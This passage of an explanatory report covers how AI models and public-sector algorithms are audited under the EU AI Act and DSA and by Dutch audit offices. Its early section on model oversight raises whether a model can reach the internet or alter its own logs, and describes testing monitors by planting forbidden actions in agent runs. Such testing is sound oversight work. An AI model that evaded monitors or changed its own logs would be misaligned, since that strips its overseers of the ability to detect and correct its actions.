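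Such scores would help an examiner decide how much weight to give an outside evaluation, but a provider could still choose the evaluator and negotiate how much access to give. The Office can address this remaining criticism under Article 92 by appointing the evaluators and setting the terms of access itself.

### What human oversight can mean for a model

Bot Mutiny quotes Virkkunen as saying that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". No article explicitly requires this for models. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, and it relies on someone who knows the system's purpose and can assign people to oversee it. The maker of the language model in the CV tool does not know how many files each recruiter has to read, and may not know that recruiters use the model.

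The model's provider can still make oversight possible for others. If the provider tells the CV vendor that the model invents reasons for its scores, the vendor can design a screen that shows the relevant lines of the CV instead of those reasons. An examiner can check whether the model's documentation lists the weaknesses the provider found in testing, much as they would check the CV tool's instructions.

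The provider also has to oversee the model during development and after release. The duty to reduce the risk of losing control gives the AI Office a legal basis for asking about this oversight. An examiner could ask who may stop a test, how quickly they can stop it, and whether the model can reach the internet or change its own logs. The Office also needs to test the answers. It could have an evaluator place forbidden actions in a set of agent runs and count how many the provider's monitors catch, which is the same method as planting errors among the recruiters' CVs.

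After a model is released, people can review only a tiny share of what it does. Suppose automatic monitoring flags one in every 1,000 of 10 million daily sessions, and 50 reviewers each examine 40 cases a day. They will see 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged sessions and none of the other 9.99 million. Whether human oversight works then depends mostly on the software that selects the cases, so an examiner should also take a random sample of unflagged sessions.

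## Independent audits of large online platforms

The DSA requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an outside audit every year. These are services that the Commission has designated because at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use them each month. The audits cover the algorithms that rank search results, recommend videos and remove posts, and the first reports came out in November 2024. The AI Office can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but it is not known to have done so.

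### From risk assessment to publication

Suppose the city's recruiters use the CV tool inside a professional network of that size. Under Article 34, the network's owner must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year. Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act* that these include illegal content and negative effects on human rights, elections, public security, public health and minors. The owner would therefore have to consider whether the ranking disadvantages older users. If it does, Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risk, such as removing graduation years from the data.

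Under Article 37, the owner then pays an outside firm to check whether it has met these and its other DSA duties. The auditor reaches one of three conclusions for each duty, which Google (2025) lists in its reply to its own audit: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" means the company complies but could improve something. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

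If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends specific measures, and the platform's owner has one month to respond in an implementation report. Article 42 requires the owner to publish the risk assessment, the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit report. The owner may remove confidential passages from the public version, but the authorities get the full text.

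A company can wait until the audit is finished to publish its risk assessment, so the public may read about a risk more than a year after the company assessed it. The first platforms had to assess their risks by the end of August 2023, and most of those assessments became public in November 2024.

### Rules for the auditors

An auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules are fairly strict, but the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, just as most providers choose and pay their notified bodies.

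*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules on methods and evidence. The auditor must reach its conclusions with high but not absolute confidence. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and supply information on its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) explains that the regulation always requires auditors to analyse whether a platform, including its algorithmic systems, complies. If they still have "reasonable doubts", they must also run tests. They may test an algorithm even without such doubts.

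A good test would examine both what the algorithm does and what its documentation describes. Suppose an auditor creates 100 accounts on a video platform. Half of them watch every video about sadness to the end and skip the rest, while the other half watch videos at random. After an hour, videos about sadness make up 30% of recommendations in the first group and 5% in the second. The auditor then repeats the test with the platform's safeguard against repetitive content switched off, and the first group's share rises only to 32%. The safeguard exists and works as documented, but it hardly changes what people see, so the auditor could not reasonably call it effective.

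### Results of the first three rounds

Large accounting firms did most of the early audits. EY audited five of the eight social media platforms in the first round (Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat), KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting.

The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG has a commercial interest in these audits, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

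| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Fully positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Negative conclusions on individual duties | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the conclusions on individual duties because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 50 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, it would have a 95% chance of failing overall. Readers can therefore learn very little from a negative overall opinion, since a platform that acknowledges complaints too slowly can get the same opinion as one that ignores serious risks to children.

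In 2025, platforms most often failed on the procedural duty to promptly tell people who had reported content what the platform had decided and how they could challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this duty in 43% of the reports.

Audit results for recommender systems improved between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, 13% to 25% of conclusions were negative, depending on the duty, and in 2025 none were. But these duties, in Articles 27 and 38, only require a platform to explain the main factors behind its recommendations, let users change any options it offers, and provide at least one version not based on profiling. A feed can meet all of them and still be harmful. Even on transparency, KPMG found that many platforms gave too little detail on how much weight each factor carries.

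Article 20(6) requires human oversight of decisions on users' complaints. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and a platform may not leave them to software alone. In 2025, 90% of the conclusions on this duty were positive and none were negative, but these percentages do not show how many wrong decisions the staff corrected. To find out, an auditor would have to plant errors among the complaints, as an examiner might do with the recruiters' CVs.

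Some platforms had not yet published their third-round reports by early December 2026, so a full count was not available. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI Consulting rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

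### Where auditors declined to conclude

In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both sets included the core duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission was investigating the platforms, and EY argued that the Commission might hold significant evidence that EY had not seen.

The argument has some merit, since an auditor who gives a clean opinion shortly before the Commission finds an infringement will look careless. But Holznagel points out that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. FTI Consulting was in the same position with X and still examined its risk assessments, reporting that it had seen no evidence that X had carried them out robustly and effectively. Other auditors could also report what they found and state what they did not know. Otherwise, the audits will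 include no findings on the duties that most concern the Commission.

The gaps continued in 2025, when auditors could not reach a conclusion on risk mitigation for 17% of the services. Auditors also treated open investigations inconsistently. They gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, but gave X a negative opinion for the same reason, although it had no negative conclusion on any individual duty.

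### The Commission's own technical work

The Commission can draw on its own experts as well as the platforms' auditors. In April 2023 it launched the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) to provide scientific and technical expertise for enforcing the DSA, according to ECAT (2026). The Commission's Joint Research Centre hosts ECAT, which works closely with the department that enforces the DSA. ECAT (2024) reported in its newsletter that it had contributed to investigations of individual platforms.

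In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, the European Commission raised concerns about features including infinite scroll, autoplay and the personalised recommender. IT-Online reports that investigators had analysed TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to requests for information, reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts.

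On 6 November, the Commission added a preliminary finding on "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments. The Commission objected that the company had not analysed them properly or introduced adequate safeguards. Officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

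The suspected breaches concern Articles 34 and 35 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). In TikTok's first audit, KPMG declined to reach a conclusion on the central parts of both articles. The European Commission's findings are not final, and TikTok can still examine the evidence and respond. The Commission's short announcement of the November findings, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, does not mention ECAT, so it is unclear how much of the technical work the centre did.

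### Whether the audits are rigorous enough

Holznagel mainly criticizes auditors for letting platforms decide what the law means. In its contract with Meta, EY agreed not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Its report on Facebook largely repeats the text of the DSA and adds Meta's own definitions where they exist. For example, Meta interpreted the duty to handle certain complaints "without undue delay" as a 72-hour limit. An auditor that accepts this limit can check whether Meta meets it, but not whether it is too long.

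Auditors can reply that the Commission's regulation refers to the platform's benchmarks when it explains how to set audit criteria. Holznagel accepts that the wording is ambiguous but argues that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA. This is the better reading, because a regulation that supplements the DSA cannot replace the DSA's standard with the company's. Publishing the benchmarks is still useful because outsiders can now dispute the 72-hour benchmark.

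In its report on YouTube, EY also declined to give any opinion or assurance about how the platform's algorithms are designed, run and monitored. It did compare the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender with the public description of the recommender's main parameters, and found that they matched. This check shows that the description is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the recommendations are harmful.

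The vagueness of the term "systemic risk" also makes audits difficult. KPMG found that auditors and platforms interpreted Articles 34 and 35 broadly and subjectively, and concluded that they need more guidance. Guidance seems to help, since the guidelines on minors give companies and auditors a common text to compare measures with. However, those guidelines are not binding, and many other risks have no equally detailed text. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress between the first two rounds in how platforms dealt with risks to elections and public debate.

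The official view is more favourable. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*, the first EU report on systemic risks considered the platforms' measures effective despite the scale of the problems. But PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* notes that the report draws partly on the platforms' own risk assessments and audits. The report therefore cannot independently confirm that those documents are reliable.

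Critics also object that the public gets too little detail. Holznagel found that EY described its tests too abstractly to show which screens, accounts or inputs it had tried. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, recommended that the Commission reassess a DSA document it had withheld and aim to grant the widest possible access to it. Some secrecy is justified, because describing in detail how a platform detects fraud would help fraudsters, but that is a poor reason to leave out how many accounts an auditor tested.

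### Researchers as a second check

Article 40 lets researchers outside the platform and its audit firm examine these claims. Researchers who meet certain conditions can access public data, such as posts and view counts. Those who pass stricter vetting can also request internal data through a national authority, under detailed rules in force since 29 October 2025. They could use such data to study whether repetitive feeds affect real people, which an auditor's test accounts cannot show.

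Researchers choose their own questions and are not paid by the platform. Their published findings could give an auditor the "reasonable doubts" that make tests compulsory. However, research takes time, and a team studying teenagers' sleep will not check whether a platform meets dozens of other legal duties.

Researchers have had difficulty getting access to platform data. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary finding that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made it unduly burdensome for researchers to request public data, leaving them with partial or unreliable data. In the 2025 audits, no platform received a negative conclusion on Article 40, but auditors could not reach a conclusion on access to public data for 24% of the services. The results on access to internal data mean little because no researcher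 requested it under the new procedure during the audit period.

### AI built into a platform

Since the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, these risk assessments and audits have also been the first step in assessing AI built into a very large platform or search engine. The Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for an opinion on any risk assessment under the AI Act and on whether a prohibition applies. The Office can still investigate and penalise breaches afterwards, so a positive audit opinion does not protect a company from a case under the AI Act.

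The two laws require different checks of the CV tool in the professional network. A DSA auditor might conclude that the owner properly assessed the risk of age discrimination. Once the high-risk rules apply, the AI Office would still have to check whether the screen lets recruiters understand and override a score.

Audit reports on services that change quickly can be out of date by the time they are published. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. If its first audit follows the same schedule as the first platforms' audits, the report will become public around March 2028. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models the auditor examined.

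A company's risk assessment may also draw attention away from its AI. The Commission is investigating X over the risk that its chatbot Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent. Scott and Jahangir found that X acknowledges in its 2026 assessment that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but treats them mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere. An official who started with that document would learn little about Grok's safeguards. The AI Act's ban on systems that generate such images took effect on 2 December, so the AI Office can test Grok directly, without waiting for X's next audit.

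## Auditing the systems that governments use

When a public body uses a faulty algorithm, the people it harms usually have no way to avoid it, whereas people who distrust a platform's feed can close their account. A family that needs housing benefit, for example, cannot apply to another government. Public bodies can also stop a car, reclaim an income or refuse a residence permit.

Supervision is harder too, because the state both uses the system and enforces the rules. Some countries do not let their authorities fine public bodies, and in those that do, a fine only moves money from one public account to another. The Dutch data protection authority warned in its annual report for 2023 that government agencies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminate. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) also reports that the authority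 criticised the government for hiring private firms to examine its own privacy violations.

State audit offices are better placed to examine the AI systems that governments use because they are independent of ministers. They can also do this work now, before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From April 2013, the Dutch benefits office, then part of the tax administration, used a risk model to choose which applications its staff would check by hand. The model selected the applications most likely to contain errors, and the number selected depended on how many the staff could handle. The applicant's nationality was one of the factors it used.

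Officials, not the model, stopped families' benefits, and they often reclaimed a family's entire childcare support over a small mistake or an unproven suspicion. According to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022), tens of thousands of families suffered, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities. The article begins with Chermaine Leysner, who received a letter in 2012 demanding repayment of her allowance going back to 2008. The model was not yet in use when she received the letter, so it could not have caused the demand.

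The national ombudsman criticised the benefits office in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament then uncovered how many families it had harmed. In July 2020 the office stopped using the model because it did not comply with the GDPR. The data protection authority found that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry published its report in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state promised each affected parent at least €30,000.

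An auditor with a list of the model's inputs could have found the nationality factor in 2013. To find that officials were reclaiming whole years of support over minor errors, the auditor would also have had to read case files and follow what happened to families after the model selected them.

### The Netherlands Court of Audit's framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examines every ministry's annual report. Irrgang (2021), in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*, describes this as an assessment of ministers' spending, management and policy results. The court's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) describes it as checking whether the policy achieved the desired results, whether the ministry is well run, and whether it handled its money according to the rules.

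The Netherlands Court of Audit published a framework for auditing algorithms from five perspectives in 2021. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the court concluded that the government designed its algorithms around its own interests rather than those of citizens.

| Perspective | Example of what auditors ask |
|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Does the organisation regularly weigh the algorithm's risks against its benefits? |
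| Model and data | Could the choice of model or data create bias? |
| Privacy | Does the organisation collect only the personal data it needs? |
| IT management | Who can change the algorithm, and do they leave a record? |
| Ethics | Can a person check the algorithm's decisions? |

The auditors attach ethical principles, such as fairness and human autonomy, to questions under the other four headings instead of listing questions about ethics separately.

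The framework covers both simple rules and machine learning, as *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* explains. This makes it broader than the AI Act, under which a program that only applies fixed rules written by people may not count as an AI system. An error in such a program can still deprive thousands of people of a benefit.

### The audit of nine algorithms

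In 2022 the Court of Audit applied the framework to nine algorithms, each from a different organisation. The auditors looked for algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. They also wanted a range of policy areas and techniques. Because they chose risky cases, their results do not show what share of all government algorithms would fail.

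For *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer's auditors asked each organisation to explain and document how it limited every risk in the framework. At least two auditors then rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk, unless the context or another measure reduced it. The organisations could respond and send more evidence before the whole team settled the result. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on one or more of the main points.

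| What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the addresses for traffic fines | Passed | |
| Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed | |
| Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Passed | |
| Assesses claims for housing benefit | Failed | IT management |
| Assesses claims for the state pension | Failed | IT management |
| Assesses businesses' claims for Covid support | Failed | IT management |
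| Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No bias check or privacy assessment |
| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Poor control of outsourced work |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | The agency could not check its supplier's algorithm |

All six organisations that failed were unable to show that only authorised staff could access or change their algorithms. If an unauthorised employee can alter the rules for housing benefit, earlier tests of those rules are weak evidence that they still work as intended.

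The passport agency had outsourced its algorithm without clear agreements on what the supplier had to disclose. As a result, it did not know which features of a photo the software considered and could not tell whether the software rejected some groups' photos more often. A better contract would have helped the agency more than a simpler algorithm. Technical complexity was seldom an obstacle for the auditors, who got access to most of the models and could broadly explain how they worked.

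A pass is limited evidence that an algorithm works well, because the auditors checked whether organisations controlled their risks and did not measure how often each algorithm was wrong. They could not rule out bias in some of the algorithms, because most of the organisations had never looked for it. The enterprise agency had not analysed the differences between the Covid support that businesses claimed and what it granted, so nobody knew whether it had rejected the right claims.

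In response to the audit, the state secretary for digitalisation asked experts in the ministries whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms, and they said it was. Some of the organisations disputed the findings. The Algemene Rekenkamer called the replies from the police and the migration department worrying and suggested that their minister tell them to deal with the risks, but it could not order them to do so.

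### Later Dutch audits

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed AI across central government. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), organisations were using or had tested 433 systems, of which 120 were in regular use and 167 were still experiments. They had not properly assessed the dangers of about half of these systems. About two thirds of the systems were less concerning because they mainly improved internal work, such as turning speech into text, and did not directly affect the public (Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government*, 2024). The auditors warned that the AI Act gives government bodies an incentive not to classify a system as high-risk, because high-risk systems must meet strict requirements.

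The Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) covered iTrechter in its May 2026 report, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*. iTrechter is a police system that analyses data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. The police write profiles of criminal behaviour, and a vehicle that fits one produces a "hit". A public prosecutor must approve each profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. Officers decide whether to follow up a hit, and they need further signs of suspicious behaviour before they can use their powers. The auditors checked 48 risks in the work of a team that patrols main roads and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly.

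The police had not carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires, and the software was so old that it could fail beyond repair. They had been planning for five years to replace it. The team also kept no record of what came of its hits. If it followed up 100 of 1,000 hits, nobody could say whether those 100 had led to 50 arrests or none.

When members of parliament then asked about discrimination, the Algemene Rekenkamer replied in its *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that the police justify the characteristics in each profile with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. But the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, and for about half of the profiles examined, they had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data. Without a record of whom officers stop and what they find, it would be very hard to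 tell whether a neutral-looking profile mostly leads officers to stop innocent people from one group.

Government inspectors also examine such systems. In February 2026 Dutch inspectors found errors in OxRec, an algorithm that estimates whether offenders will commit another crime. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that it underestimated the risk in most cases, particularly for drug users and people with serious psychological problems. The probation service stopped using OxRec while reconsidering such tools. Staff may have trusted it too much, since they reportedly heard on an internal podcast that their own judgement without it was "as reliable as flipping a coin".

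The inspectors also objected that OxRec relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. Seena Fazel, one of its developers, disputed this in NL Times (2026), saying that researchers had adapted the model for the Netherlands and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. Both sides could be partly right, because a model can be sound when published and still go wrong in daily use. The best way to settle this is to compare the scores that probation officers received with what the offenders later did.

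### A joint guide for auditors

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a shared guide, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, because public auditors had little guidance on the subject. They published it in 2020 and updated it in 2023. The Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes the guide as the first of its kind agreed internationally, and notes that it includes a catalogue of audit steps.

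The guide draws partly on experience with ordinary software projects because there were few machine-learning cases to learn from. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from Britain's NAO, reports that the office did not often come across such models in public decision-making but expected to see more in future.

Norway's audit office, the Riksrevisjonen, combined the joint guide with the Dutch framework for its 2023–24 audit of AI in central government. Under its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, auditors ask whether an agency reassesses the risks at fixed intervals and whether it has considered the surrounding IT and data preparation as well as the application itself. The shared questions should make it easier to compare results between countries, but an agency can answer them all well and still run a system that makes bad predictions.

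### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Starting in 2021, Amsterdam spent several years trying to build Smart Check, a welfare-fraud algorithm that would be both fair and useful. It was meant to pick out new welfare applications that needed further investigation, and an employee would then check each one. According to the city's register entry, the algorithm was trained on historical data and uses 15 data points.

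Amsterdam took more precautions than most. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, by the technology speaker Mark van Rijmenam, describes how the city consulted interested groups, left sensitive characteristics out of the 15 factors and chose an "explainable boosting machine". This type of model largely adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score.

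The first version still unfairly targeted migrants and men, even though it left out nationality, probably because other factors were related to nationality. The developers then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others so that the model would be less likely to repeat an old imbalance. Before the pilot, the city tested the algorithm for bias again, looking at characteristics including age, country of birth and nationality.

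The city then tried Smart Check on real applications. The pilot showed bias against women, whereas the first version had been biased against men. The algorithm was also not effective enough, and the city scrapped it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later examined several versions of the algorithm and data from the pilot, which the city had released after a public records request. The Rainforest Journalism Fund presents the investigation as a test of whether such an algorithm can ever be fair.

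A single failure cannot settle that question, but it shows why tests on old data are not enough. Data from past investigations cover only the people officials chose to investigate, and new applicants may differ from them. Correcting one imbalance can also create another, so developers have to recheck every group after each change.

A pilot must be large enough to reveal a bias. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags 15 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men whose applications are in order. The difference is 5 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 14, so chance could explain it. With 60 of 400 women and 40 of 400 men, the rates do not change, but the interval narrows to about 0.4 to 9.6. The city would then have reasonable evidence of a bias, though only a rough idea of its size. To estimate how many errors the algorithm missed, the city would also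 have to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications.

Amsterdam tested whether the algorithm was better than its existing method and dropped it when it was not, which is what an audit should do. The city could have reduced the risk to applicants by first running the algorithm in the background, while caseworkers chose whom to investigate as before, without seeing its results. But dropping an algorithm does not make human selection fair. A separate investigation at the Dutch tax administration found messages in which staff judged fraud risk by people's nationality and appearance.

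### What the registers leave out

Citizens, journalists and auditors can learn from a public register that a system exists. The Netherlands has a national Algorithm Register, and some cities, including Amsterdam, have built their own. In 2024, only 5% of the 433 AI systems in the Court of Audit's survey appeared in the national register, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed nearly all of them. Many of the unregistered systems were experiments or internal tools.

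Even a complete list would give outsiders only a starting point. In 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) filed formal information requests with ten Dutch municipalities to get their impact assessments and bias analyses. It wanted to see, for example, whether municipalities keep their data up to date. An algorithm that uses old figures may wrongly exclude someone from welfare who once had too much money to qualify but no longer does.

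Public authorities that use high-risk AI systems will have to register in the EU database, but the database will leave out algorithms too simple to count as AI and AI systems whose uses are not listed in Annex III. National registers will therefore still be useful. They would be more reliable if audit offices regularly compared them with ministries' contracts and software inventories, which would probably include systems that ministries forgot to register.

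### Older systems and the 2030 deadline

Many systems that governments already use will not have to meet the high-risk requirements when these start to apply in December 2027, because Article 111(2) exempts unchanged older systems. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The 2026 amendments postponed the start of the high-risk rules but did not change this deadline. Public authorities using systems listed in Annex III originally had four years between the two dates, and now have two years and eight months. The shorter gap does not benefit the people affected by these systems, who still have to wait until 2030.

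The rule could encourage authorities to buy early. If a city starts using a CV-ranking tool in November 2027, it may avoid the high-risk duties for almost three years, whereas a city that starts using a new product in January 2028 has to meet them immediately. The wording could also lead to disputes over products sold to both companies and public authorities. A vendor might argue that it designed its tool for companies, so the tool was never "intended to be used by public authorities" and the 2030 deadline does not apply. The vendor's sales material and its contract with the city would be good evidence against that argument.

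The prohibitions, the GDPR and discrimination law apply to older systems in the meantime. Audit offices can also examine these systems, and should probably start with those their governments are least likely to replace before 2030.

The same rules apply to EU institutions. The EDPS supervises these institutions, except for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. AI components of the EU's large migration and border databases have even longer to comply, until the end of 2030, if they are in service before 2 August 2027.

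The EDPS is independent of the institutions it supervises, but they help write its rules. In January 2022 it ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data on people with no established link to crime. Legislators changed Europol's rules a few months later so that it could keep much of the data. A national audit office can face the same problem, since a government with a parliamentary majority can often legalise a practice that auditors have criticised.

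### Whether auditors may question a system's existence

It is partly a political choice whether police should scan every passing car, or whether a city should use software to look for welfare fraud. The usual view is that elected politicians make such choices and auditors examine how officials carry them out. British law expressly bars the NAO from questioning the merits of policy objectives. When members of the Dutch parliament asked in 2026 whether government bodies should have one digital workplace or two, the Algemene Rekenkamer called this a political choice and made no recommendation.

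Auditors have good reasons for this restraint. Nobody elects them to set policy, and an office that campaigned against particular systems would soon lose the trust of the parties that support those systems. Its findings on security or bias would then be taken less seriously.

Checking only whether officials run a system lawfully is too narrow, because a system can have secure access, complete files and a prosecutor's approval and still achieve nothing. The Court of Audit's mandate includes the results of policy, so it can ask what a system is for, what it costs, and whether it does better than a simpler method or none at all. If the police cannot show that iTrechter's hits produce results, the auditors may report that its benefits are unproven without deciding how much surveillance is acceptable on a motorway.

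The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) warns that taking an algorithm out of use also carries risks, because civil servants then have more manual work and get fewer warnings of possible misuse. That is a fair point, but an audit office that reports the risks of switching a system off should be just as ready to report a lack of evidence for keeping it on.

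Courts can go further than auditors when a system breaks the law. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data to look for benefit fraud, violated the right to private life. The government stopped using the system. Poland stopped profiling unemployed people at its job centres in 2019, after criticism from its audit office and a ruling by its constitutional court.

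If a system is lawful, parliament or the city council decides whether to keep paying for it, and needs the auditors' evidence before voting. A useful audit would therefore state what the system was meant to achieve, what it has achieved and whom it has harmed. If the ministry never collected that information, the auditors should say so prominently, because politicians may otherwise take a list of well-managed risks as proof that the system works.
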